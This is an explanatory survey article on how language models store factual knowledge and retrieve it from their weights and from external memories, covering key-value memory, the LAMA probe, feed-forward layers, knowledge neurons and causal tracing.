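# Retrieving stored knowledge from AI model weights and external memories

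## What does it mean to store a fact in a model and look it up?

For language models, knowledge retrieval means getting a particular fact back from where training or a user stored it. A chatbot that answers "Nairobi" when someone asks for the capital of Kenya may have produced the name from its weights, the numbers it learned in training, or it may have found the name by searching a collection of documents. Researchers describe both as lookups, using the same terms: keys, values and queries. Either lookup can fail even when the fact is stored.

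### Inside a language model

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It answers questions the same way, with no separate step for finding the answer. After the text "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" and a marker for the answer, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and after "Charles" it gives "Darwin" a high probability, because its training text contained many questions followed by answers and a great deal about Darwin.

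A model's weights are numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay fixed while the model answers. The general term for numbers set by training is parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them.

Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar blocks, from a dozen to a hundred or so. The transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's hidden state, and every block adds something to it. Each block has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward layer. Attention lets a token's hidden state draw on those of earlier tokens. In the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", from an earlier draft of the textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), attention can carry information about the chicken to the word "it". The feed-forward layer then processes each token's hidden state separately.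 It expands the vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer), sets any negative numbers to zero and shrinks the vector back to its original length.

Parametric memory is the knowledge in a model's trained weights. External memory is a store outside the weights that the model can query, such as an index of documents, a database, or the notes that an agent (a model carrying out a task over many steps) has saved. *The AI Hippocampus*, a survey of the field by Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), uses the terms "implicit" and "explicit" for roughly this division and treats agents' memories as a third category. External memory supplies information that training could not have covered, such as this morning's news or a hospital's patient records. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input before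 the model writes its answer.

### Three ways to address an item

Model weights and external memories both need a way to get from a question to the right content. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) distinguishes the information used to find an item from the item's content. The key is the pattern an item is stored under, the query is the pattern used to search for it, and the value is the content returned. Similarly, the entries in a book's index help a reader find a page but contain almost none of its content.

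Suppose a store holds four capital cities, and someone looking up the capital of Kenya hits the key next to K and types "Jenya". The table shows the information each addressing method can use.

| Country (key) | Capital (value) | Numbered slot | Hash of the name | Letters in common with "Jenya", place by place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Japan | Tokyo | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Kenya | Nairobi | 3 | 0 | 4 |
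| Peru | Lima | 4 | 4 | 1 |

With addressing by exact location, the store holds only the capitals, in numbered slots, and whoever asks must supply the number. Suppose a program gets the number from an alphabetical list of the countries by taking the last entry that does not come after the typed word. "Jenya" falls between Japan and Kenya, so the program opens slot 2 and returns Tokyo. The failure is silent because slot 2 holds only a valid capital, with no country name that could reveal the mistake.

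A hash is a number that a fixed rule computes from the key, and the store uses it as the address. Here the rule adds up the letters' places in the alphabet and keeps the remainder after division by eight. Kenya gets 0. "Jenya" gets 7, the same as France. This is called a collision, when two different keys have the same address. If the store keeps each key beside its value, it can compare "Jenya" with "France" and report a miss, so the user can try again. If the designer leaves the keys out to save space, the table returns Paris for "Jenya" without any warning.

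Addressing by similarity compares the query with every key and returns the value of the closest one. "Jenya" matches "Kenya" in four letter positions and no other country in more than one, so the store returns Nairobi, which is the best outcome of the three for this query. The same tolerance causes errors when the right answer is not in the store. "Jamaica" matches "Japan" in three positions, so the store returns Tokyo. Requiring at least four matching letters would reject "Jamaica", but it would also reject the misspelling "Kennia", which matches "Kenya" in only three positions. Real systems face the same trade-off, although they compare embeddings instead of letters. An embedding is a vector that represents a text or token, and training arranges these vectors so that related items tend to lie close together.

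Transformers use a softened form of the third method. Attention computes a query vector for the current token, and a key and a value vector for that token and each earlier one. It scores every key against the query, uses the softmax function to turn the scores into proportions that add up to one, and returns the values blended in those proportions. With the letter counts from the table as scores, softmax would give Nairobi about 89% of the weight, Tokyo and Lima between 4 and 5% each, and Paris the small remainder. One could instead give all the weight to the best match. Gershman and colleagues call that ideal when there is no noise, but a small disturbance can then make the memory return a quite different item instead of the right one.

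Attention computes its keys and values from the text in the context, so it searches that text. Looking up knowledge stored in the weights requires keys and values that training has fixed. The feed-forward layer is the usual candidate because its equations are almost identical to those of a key-value memory, as *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) points out.

Weights also differ from the four-row table in that items need not have rows of their own. Gershman and colleagues describe one of the earliest formal models, Kohonen's correlation matrix memory, which keeps all its items in a single grid of numbers, *M*. To store a pair, the memory multiplies each number in the key *k* by each number in the value *v* and adds the products to the grid. To read, it multiplies the query *q* by the grid. Up to a constant, the result is

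(*q*·*k*₁)*v*₁ + (*q*·*k*₂)*v*₂ + (*q*·*k*₃)*v*₃ + (*q*·*k*₄)*v*₄

where *q*·*k* measures how well a query and a key line up. Let the query be exactly Kenya's key, *k*₃. The third term then gives Nairobi, as it should. The other three terms disappear only if Kenya's key is at right angles to the keys of France, Japan and Peru. Where the keys overlap, some Paris, Tokyo and Lima leaks into the answer. This leakage is interference: error in a retrieved value that comes from other items in the same weights. It differs from a collision, in which two keys share one entry outright. Interference can be slight, and it can grow as items accumulate although no two keys are the same.

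### The language model as a knowledge base

The idea of using a trained model in place of a database can be traced fairly clearly to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). A conventional knowledge base stores facts as triples, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), and answers queries of the form (Dante, born-in, X). Filling one from ordinary text takes a chain of specialised software, and errors build up along the chain. Petroni and colleagues instead proposed giving a language model the sentence "Dante was born in ___". They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill such a gap correctly.

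Their test, the LAMA probe, used one hand-written sentence pattern for each relation in its main sets of facts, accepted only single-token answers and had each model rank a common vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens. The strongest model was BERT-large, which predicts a missing word from the text on both sides of it. Its first choice was right 74.5% of the time for one-to-one relations such as "capital of", but only 24.3% of the time for many-to-many relations, where a subject can have several correct objects and an object several subjects. Over all 41 relations taken from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, it scored 32.3%. A conventional extraction system scored 33.8%, but it had been given sentences likely to express the facts and generous help with matching names. Petroni and colleagues wrote that BERT-large might have learned which names tend to occur together without "understanding" the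 sentences.

They also argued that the scores were a lower bound, since a different wording sometimes got a better result from the same model. They compared this to a knowledge base that stores a relation as "works-For" and returns nothing to a user who asks for "is-working-for", however many employers it holds. The analogy fits exact and hashed lookup well but fits a language model less well, because a language model ranks some word first whatever the question, and a wrong first choice looks just like a right one. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT-large gave Rome almost the same score as the correct answer, Florence.

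Later work confirmed that wording mattered. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives the example of "Obama is a ___ by profession", which a model may complete less accurately than "Obama worked as a ___". *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that more varied prompts raised BERT's scores significantly. Placing a relevant passage before the question did too, but the passage is external memory, so the test no longer measures the weights alone. Work in this area continues. *REAP* (2026) concerns building a knowledge base from a language model that has no documents to consult, and it cites a shared task from the same year on predicting complete knowledge-base entries.

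### Stored, located, retrieved, used

A gap-filling score combines four separate issues: whether the weights hold the fact, where they hold it, whether a question can bring it out, and whether the model's final answer draws on it. When BERT-large gets Conti's birthplace wrong, the fact may never have reached the weights, or this particular sentence may have failed to bring it out, and the score doesn't show which.

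*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tests the first and third questions separately. A fact is encoded if it is present in the weights, which the paper infers from the model's behaviour. The model sees a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the fact's final name and has to supply the name, either by continuing the text or by answering a question put at the end of it. The fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds in more than half of the gradable attempts at either task. The model recalls an encoded fact if it can produce it in answer to a question, without the original passage. The standard for recall is stricter, since the model must pass on all four questions, two that ask for the second name in the fact and two that ask for the first. By these measures, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95 to 98% of the 2,150 facts tested but fail to recall 25 to 33% of them when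 they answer without intermediate reasoning.

Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded after one success but doesn't count as known if the model fails any of the four questions. The standard for knowledge is defensible, because a user who asks only one of the questions gets no benefit from the other three. Still, "encoded" here means that the model can produce the fact given the right context. A model might occasionally guess the name from the passage, and both tasks might fail to detect an encoded fact.

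None of this shows where a fact is stored. Even when a model produces a fact reliably, researchers may disagree about which weights are responsible. Jia and colleagues list two main hypotheses, one that factual knowledge is mostly in the feed-forward layers and the other that attention plays the larger role. They also describe work that traces facts to connections among many components.

The fourth question matters most when two memories conflict. A user may give the model a document that names a different capital for a country than the one stored in its weights. Jia and colleagues describe research that steers a model towards either the fact in its context or the fact from its training by changing how its attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) behave. So even when both facts are available, the answer depends on which one the model uses. External memory makes the first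 two questions easy to answer, since an engineer can open the database and read the entry. It doesn't settle the third and fourth, because the search may miss the entry, or the model may receive it and still answer from its weights.

Claims that a lookup is reliable also differ in which queries they cover. An average-case guarantee means a low error rate over queries drawn from a stated distribution, but particular queries can still fail every time. A fixed-query guarantee means that a randomised structure answers any given query correctly with high probability, provided whoever chose the query did not know the structure's random choices. A guarantee against an adaptive adversary means that the answers stay correct, with high probability, even when someone picks each new query after seeing the answers to earlier ones.

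The scores from LAMA and from Calderon and colleagues are averages over facts that researchers selected. Unless a user's questions resemble the researchers' own, such an average is weaker than even the first of these guarantees. The hash table of capitals shows how the other two guarantees differ. Suppose the table picks its divisor at random and doesn't store the country names. A misspelling chosen before the divisor is picked will probably not return Paris if the table is large enough. But someone who can keep entering words and seeing which ones return Paris can work out the divisor, and then find as many words that wrongly return Paris as they like.

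## How do a transformer's weights turn a name into a fact?

To complete "Beats Music is owned by", a transformer has to use the tokens of the company's name to produce the token "Apple". Researchers know roughly which layers matter, and in what order, when a model answers a simple question correctly. They understand much less about the arithmetic that turns a name into facts about the person or thing it refers to.

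### Keys and values in a feed-forward layer

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, which makes them an obvious place to look for stored facts. Leaving out minor constant terms, the formula for one layer is

FF(*x*) = *f*(*x* · *K*ᵀ) · *V*

where *x* is a token's hidden state, *K* and *V* are grids of numbers fixed by training, and *f* is the step that sets negative numbers to zero. The layer first scores *x* against every row of *K*, using the same comparison as Kohonen's memory. It then multiplies each row of *V* by the score of the corresponding row of *K* and adds up the results.

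Suppose *x* is (2, 1) and *K* has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). The scores are 2, 1 and −1, and *f* changes the last one to 0, so the output is twice the first row of *V* plus the second row.

In the key-value interpretation, each row of *K* is a key that matches some pattern in the text so far, and the corresponding row of *V* is its value, which the layer adds to the hidden state when the pattern occurs. Researchers usually call such a pair of rows a neuron. Unlike the proportions in attention, neurons' scores don't have to add up to one, so many neurons can contribute strongly at once.

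The formula doesn't show that the keys match anything a person would recognise. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys in each layer. The researchers drew ten keys at random from every layer, 160 in all. For each key, they scored the opening words of every training sentence, cut off at every possible point, and kept the 25 highest-scoring texts. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Depending on the layer, the patterns covered 65 to 80% of the texts. Keys in the first nine layers mostly matched surface features, such as a text ending in the word "substitutes". Keys in the later layers more often matched topics, such as television shows.

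The success rate of 160 out of 160 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three texts out of 25 is a lenient standard, only one person judged each key, and the test excluded all the texts that activated a key more weakly. The patterns are also much broader than facts. For example, a key that matches television shows is not enough by itself to identify who owns Beats Music.

The values fit this interpretation less well than the keys do. To find the word each value makes most likely, the researchers multiplied the value by the grid that the model uses to turn its final hidden state into word probabilities. They then compared that word with the one that actually followed the key's best-matching text. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10, and from layer 11 the rate rose to only 3.5%. Chance would give about 0.0004%, so the connection is real, but even in the upper layers the words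 differ for the great majority of neurons. The researchers suggest that the lower layers may encode words differently, in which case this method wouldn't work there.

A single text also activated between 10 and 50% of the keys in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the word ranked highest in the layer's combined output was not ranked highest in any of its individual values. The feed-forward layer is therefore more like Kohonen's grid of overlapping items than a table with a row for each fact.

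### From the name to the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) followed whole questions through the layers, whereas the 2020 test concerned single neurons. Each question names a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (is owned by), and the model has to supply the attribute (Apple). They used GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), each with about 1,200 questions that the model answered correctly.

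The model first has to combine the parts of the name. Most names consist of several tokens, and because attention only looks back, the last token is the first place where the whole name can be available. In "Diana, Princess of Wales", the last word on its own is a country. "Princess of" makes it a title that several women have held, and "Diana" narrows it down to one person. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a layer-by-layer decoding of this name. It argues that a transformer uses several early layers of attention and feed-forward computation to recognise a common name like this, and that this is wasteful because the result hardly varies from one text to another.

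In the second step, which Geva and colleagues call enrichment, the model adds facts about the subject to the hidden state of the name's last token. To observe this, they used the hidden state at each layer to rank the whole vocabulary, then calculated what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. At the last token of the name, the share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at other positions. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Little of this information was present before the first layer, where the average of the name's token embeddings scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J.

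Most of the added material came from the early feed-forward layers. Setting the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers to zero reduced the share of related tokens in GPT-2 by about 88%. Doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. But the measure is fairly crude, because it counts related words rather than true statements. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

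By this stage the name's hidden state holds information relevant to many possible questions, and the model has to select from it based on the wording of the actual question. The model generates its answer at the final token of the sentence, so information about both the relation and the subject must reach that token. Geva and colleagues traced when this happens by blocking attention from the final token to chosen earlier tokens, over nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 or five in GPT-J. Blocking the words that express the relation lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and this effect appeared at later layers. Information about the relation reached the final token before information about the subject, regardless of their order in the sentence.

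In the last step, attention extracts the attribute from the subject's hidden state. For 68.2% of questions in GPT-2, the vector that attention added to the final token in at least one layer ranked the eventual answer first in the whole vocabulary. Feed-forward layers did this for 31.3% of questions. When the researchers stopped the final token from attending to the subject, the share for attention dropped to 30.2%.

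Attention must do a good deal of selecting, not just copy the most prominent item from the subject's hidden state, because just before extraction the right answer ranked on average about 1,000th out of some 50,000 tokens there. Attention may also store some facts itself. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose weights linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. These findings are evidence against the simple view that feed-forward layers store facts and attention only moves them.

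This account is well supported for the two models tested, but it is incomplete. The tests used only questions the model answered correctly, and in nearly a third of them attention didn't rank the answer first at any layer. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that ranking the vocabulary from a middle layer only approximates what the layer contains.

Later work has found the same general pattern in other models, though the details differ. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports two sites of activity in every language model tested, one in early layers at the tokens of the name and one in middle to late layers at the final token. The early site was missing from models built on the LLaVA design, which attach an image encoder to a language model so that users can ask about a picture. This is probably because these models identify the thing in the picture only after the early layers that would have supplied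 facts about it.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared families of models by switching off attention or feed-forward outputs. Recall depended mainly on feed-forward layers in the Llama models and GPT-2 XL, but on early attention layers in the Qwen models. This difference makes it hard to generalize about where transformers store facts. The study tested whether the size of the feed-forward layer, the number of attention heads or the type of attention could explain the difference, but none did so consistently.

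### Relations as linear maps

If attention selects one attribute from an enriched hidden state, the next thing to explain is how it does so. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for some relations a very simple calculation gives nearly the same result as the model's remaining layers. The calculation is

*R*(*s*) = *W* *s* + *b*

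where *s* is the hidden state at the last token of the subject, taken from a middle layer, *W* is a grid of numbers and *b* is a fixed vector. The result stands in for the final hidden state, from which the model reads off its next word. *W* and *b* belong to the relation and don't change with the subject. For the relation "plays the instrument", a single grid should take Miles Davis to "trumpet" and Carol Jantsch to "tuba".

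Hernandez and colleagues estimated *W* from eight examples of a relation, rather than training it on correct answers. For each example, they measured how the model's final hidden state changed in response to small changes in *s*. They averaged the results to get *W*, then scaled it up by a constant because the raw estimate was too weak. They tested the method on 47 relations, using only facts the model already answered correctly and checking only the first token of each answer. Most of the results are for GPT-J.

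For 48% of the relations, the linear map gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects. The same method did much worse when applied to the subject's starting embedding, which supports the idea that early layers have to enrich the name first. The researchers also inverted the map to calculate what change to Miles Davis's hidden state would make the model answer "guitar". Such edits generally succeeded for the relations where the map was accurate, which is good evidence that the linear pattern helps produce the answer and is not just correlated with it.

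This method generally did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. For the relation between a company and its chief executive, neither it nor any other linear method Hernandez and colleagues tried matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. They suggest that such relations have too many possible answers for the model to represent linearly at a single layer, and that it instead uses a more complicated process spread over several layers. Some of the method's successes are probably due partly to relations having few possible answers, which also makes random guessing more accurate.

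How well the map works also depends on the layer. For "plays the sport of", it worked well on hidden states from layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J, then broke down sharply. The researchers attribute this to later layers discarding information about the current word to make room for predicting the next one. The breakdown disappeared when they removed the relation's wording, so that the sport came straight after the athlete's name.

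A linear map can also reveal a fact that the model fails to output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J misleading prompts, such as one that stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo before asking for the capital. The model ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time. When they applied the linear map to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first 54% of the time. So the model had often retrieved the right fact even though it didn't give it as the answer.

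*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows in theory how far this kind of selection could go. It constructs a small transformer in which each subject's embedding already contains its attributes, with a separate block of numbers for each relation. The feed-forward part stores no facts and only picks out the right block. The number of neurons it needs grows with the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects. A second version uses one attention head per relation and no feed-forward part. The proof shows that such a design is possible, but Geva and colleagues found few attributes in the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, so these models don't appear to rely on it much. A real name made of several common tokens also usually has no embedding of its own to store its attributes.

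### Fifty thousand neurons and 1,500 athletes

Enrichment is the step where the stored fact enters the hidden state. The evidence so far shows that early feed-forward layers do most of it, but not how. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) tried to find out using a narrow task, naming the sports of 1,500 real athletes, which Pythia 2.8B could do accurately. By switching off parts of the model, the team isolated five feed-forward layers, with about 50,000 neurons, that could look up the sport from the tokens of an athlete's name. This reduced model was right 86% of the time on a filtered set of athletes.

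They then tried to explain the calculation inside those five layers and, in their own judgement, largely failed. The simplest idea was that individual neurons detect a whole name in one step, activating only when a particular first name and surname occur together, but the evidence went against it. More complicated versions remained possible, but they were very numerous and harder to test.

The team came to think that part of the problem was the task itself, which requires memorising rather than generalising. A model that classifies images can use features that many images share, such as vertical edges, so a researcher who finds a neuron that detects edges has learned something about how the model works. In pure memorisation, examples may share features, such as the first name George, but these don't determine the answer. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers is almost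 no help in working out Donovan Mitchell's team.

The intermediate steps of a pure lookup therefore have no meaning beyond the individual cases. One neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge and other numbers for everyone else. A complete description of that neuron is a list of its outputs for all 1,500 athletes. The network adds up thousands of these lists, and training has adjusted them so that the total is highest for the right sport. On this view, a researcher can describe the network exactly, but no more briefly than by writing out the table of athletes and sports.

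The argument is persuasive for pure memorisation, but real facts are rarely that arbitrary. The team note that the last token of an athlete's name is enough to predict the sport better than an uninformed guess would, and that the name's cultural origin may also be a clue. They call such tasks memorisation with rules of thumb, and accept that a model could have interpretable features for the rules, though not for the exceptions. Pythia identified the athletes' sports much more accurately than they thought such clues would allow.

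The argument still allows some kinds of explanation. Each neuron might be a weak, independent predictor, with accuracy coming from the sum. Researchers could then describe how the lookup is organised without assigning a meaning to each part. Alternatively, they might trace an answer back to the training examples that produced it. The team advised treating the early feed-forward layers as a single component that turns a name into a useful vector, and studying how later layers read attributes from that vector. The linear maps that Hernandez and colleagues found are an example of this second kind of study.

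Two years later, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, still described the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear. They built feed-forward layers that store a chosen set of facts instead of taking apart the layers of a trained model.

### Neurons or learned features?

Another possible reason for the failure is that neurons are the wrong parts to study. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers have tried to break the layer's activity down into features that each stand for one recognisable concept. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to reproduce a model's internal activity from a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to predict the feed-forward layer's output from its input.

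Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the learned features improve on a model's original neurons. They ran a standard set of tests, SAEBench, on autoencoders, transcoders and the original neurons of five language models. One test trains a simple classifier to detect a concept, such as a text's sentiment, from a few features. At a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder features scored 0.846 and the original neurons 0.827. On a measure of how often a single concept is split across several features, where lower is better, the neurons scored close to zero and the autoencoder 0.087. Human judges also found meaningful concepts about as easily in the neurons as in the autoencoder features.

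These results may reflect flaws in the tests as much as in the autoencoders. An untrained version of Gemma, with random weights, scored 0.798 on the sentiment-type test. That is nearly as high as the trained model's score, so the test is weak evidence of how either model stores knowledge.

Ye and colleagues also found that most transcoder features had no close counterpart among the layer's own neurons, and they raised the possibility that the transcoder was inventing features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, searched 13 publicly available transcoders for features whose input and output weights both closely matched those of a single neuron. In Gemma models of increasing size, such features made up between 3.6 and 17.7% of all features, which agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding. But these features were active more than ten times as often as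 the others, and in late layers they accounted for over half of all feature activity. They were also the only features that reliably reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start.

Some of the remaining features detect phrases that individual neurons don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of them, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase. For neurons in ordinary models, the figure was close to zero. This matters for factual recall because many names are two-word phrases, and the result for neurons fits the *Fact Finding* team's evidence against neurons that recognise a whole name. But such features tend to change from one training run to the next, so a transcoder feature for "Angela Merkel" might conveniently describe the layer's behaviour without corresponding to any distinct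 part of it.

The comparison also helps explain why the 2020 annotators did so well. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when they looked only at the texts that activated each one most strongly. When they included weaker activations, the neurons became noticeably harder to interpret. The 2020 annotators saw only the top 25 texts for each key.

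Neither comparison tested the recall of facts directly. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) applies transcoders to questions whose answers change over time. It separates features that matter for a specific year from features common to all time-dependent questions, then switches features off or strengthens them to test their influence on the answer. Such a study can identify the features that steer a lookup towards a particular year, such as 2022. It is harder to explain how the weights produce the right name for that year, and the argument from memorisation applies to that problem too.

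### More than one route to the same fact

Whole layers are easier to study than neurons, and newer work at this level suggests that a model gets from a name to an answer by several routes rather than one. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as a sum of several independent contributions to the final prediction. Each contribution may be too weak to produce the right answer alone, but they all raise its score, and together they lift it above the alternatives.

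Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked how many layers a name has to pass through before the model can answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They froze the name's hidden state at some layer, so that every later layer received the same version, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model would still answer "German". In their worked example, this was layer 9.

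They then tested which earlier layers the model needed. They fed the name's starting embedding directly into a later layer and filled the skipped layers with hidden states from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model needed the skipped layers, its answer would change to "English". In the example, jumping to layer 5 changed the answer, but jumping to layer 4 did not, and from there the name's representation could go directly to layer 8.

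For most facts, the shortened route ended in the early or middle layers, as Geva and colleagues would have predicted. It nearly always needed more than one layer, and these were often not adjacent. So enrichment seems to be a series of dependent steps rather than a lookup at a single layer. For most facts, the researchers also found at least one other set of layers that was enough to produce the answer, usually larger than the first and deeper in the model.

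The second route is harder to interpret than the first because it appeared only when the researchers deliberately rerouted the name's hidden state. The weights can support this route, but an undisturbed model may never use it. Still, it suggests that removing one layer's contribution is a poor test of whether that layer stores a fact, because other layers may compensate. Hochman and colleagues think their results may also explain why editing a fact can work best at a layer other than the one where it appears to be stored, since an edit could succeed by interrupting any step the model needs.

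## Can a single fact be traced to particular weights?

Researchers who claim to have located a fact in a language model usually mean that a small part of the weights produces it, and that changing this part changes the fact and little else. The proposed parts range from a handful of neurons to a single layer to a small portion of every layer. Most of the evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers switch off or rewrite the part and see whether the model's answer changes. It often does, but changing weights that didn't hold the fact can also change the answer.

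### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for individual feed-forward neurons that express a fact. They used BERT-base, a smaller version of the model that did best on the LAMA probe, and gave it sentences with a missing word, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".

Their method scores each neuron separately by raising its activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and adding up how much this changes the probability of "Dublin". The researchers kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. Some of these might respond to something other than the fact, such as the sentence's grammar, so they repeated the search with about nine differently worded prompts for each fact. They then kept only the neurons that passed on a set share of the prompts. This share started at 70%, and they adjusted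 it for each relation until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five.

This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and facts with different relations shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. When the researchers ran the same procedure but scored neurons by how active they were, setting the selected neurons to zero lowered the probability by only 1.5%.

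They also tried to rewrite facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the values of the chosen neurons and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. This changed the model's answer in 48.5% of cases and produced the intended word in 34.4%. The same edit to randomly chosen neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one. So a few neurons can noticeably influence a fact. But the answer kept most of its probability without them, and about two-thirds of the edits failed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these neurons contain the fact.

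### Neurons that pass by luck

A search through enough neurons will find some that pass any test by chance. Suppose a researcher tests 400,000 neurons for an effect on a model's recall of a fact, and each unrelated neuron has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. About 400 neurons will pass by chance. If 420 pass, perhaps 20 are really connected to the fact, but the researcher can't tell which from this test.

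A control for the 420 neurons has to repeat the same search, with as many candidates and the same thresholds, where there is no fact to find, such as with shuffled answers or in a model with random weights. If that search also turns up about 400 neurons, the original result means very little. Comparing the 420 with another 420 picked at random doesn't help, because fewer than one of the random neurons would be expected to pass, so the chosen ones would look far better even if they had all passed by luck. Retesting on fresh data does help, because a neuron that passed by luck will probably fail the second time.

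The problem arises in the 2022 knowledge-neuron paper, where the model, BERT-base, has 36,864 neurons (12 layers of 3,072). At the same rate, about 37 of them would pass by chance on a single prompt, many more than the four the method keeps. Requiring a neuron to pass on several prompts reduces the risk, but less than if the prompts were independent, since they share a subject and an answer. The random neurons in the editing test had not been through any search. The most active neurons are a better control because they passed the same filters, but the researchers had not selected them for their effect on the answer.

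The suppression result has another weakness. Dai and colleagues scored neurons by adding up the changes in the answer's probability as activation rose from zero to its normal level. For a single neuron, this sum equals, apart from rounding, the difference that switching the neuron off would make. They therefore selected neurons whose removal lowers the answer's probability, and then reported that removing them lowered it. Their test on web text is more informative. The selected neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer hidden, but only 0.019 on texts collected for the subject alone.

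The method also finds few neurons per fact partly because of how its thresholds are set. The first threshold depends on the highest score, and the researchers tuned the second to leave two to five neurons, so the method will return a handful of neurons for almost any target. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied it to grammar, searching BERT for neurons that distinguish "this" and "that" from "these" and "those". They found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural.

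Luck alone can't explain this result, because switching off the plural neuron also lowered the probability of plural words that the search had not used, such as "several". But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can come before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often comes before plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons track which words tend to occur together and do not store knowledge. Switching off the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. For facts, they cite earlier tests in which knowledge-neuron edits succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

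### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the hidden states, rather than the single neurons, that matter to a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

In the first run, the model processes the prompt normally and answers "Seattle", and the researchers save all its hidden states. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell what the subject is and usually gets the answer wrong. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one hidden state, at one token and one layer, to its value from the first run. The rest of the computation then continues as usual. The effect of that hidden state is

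P("Seattle" with noise and one state restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

If restoring a single state brings back much of the lost probability, that state must carry information that the model needs for the answer.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring only the output of feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only the output of attention layers recovered up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the final token of the prompt.

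They then repeated the restorations while holding the feed-forward layers at the name's last token in their corrupted state. Restoring a hidden state in the lowest layers now had little effect, so those states had been helping through the feed-forward layers above them. Holding attention fixed instead did not weaken the restorations in the same way. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

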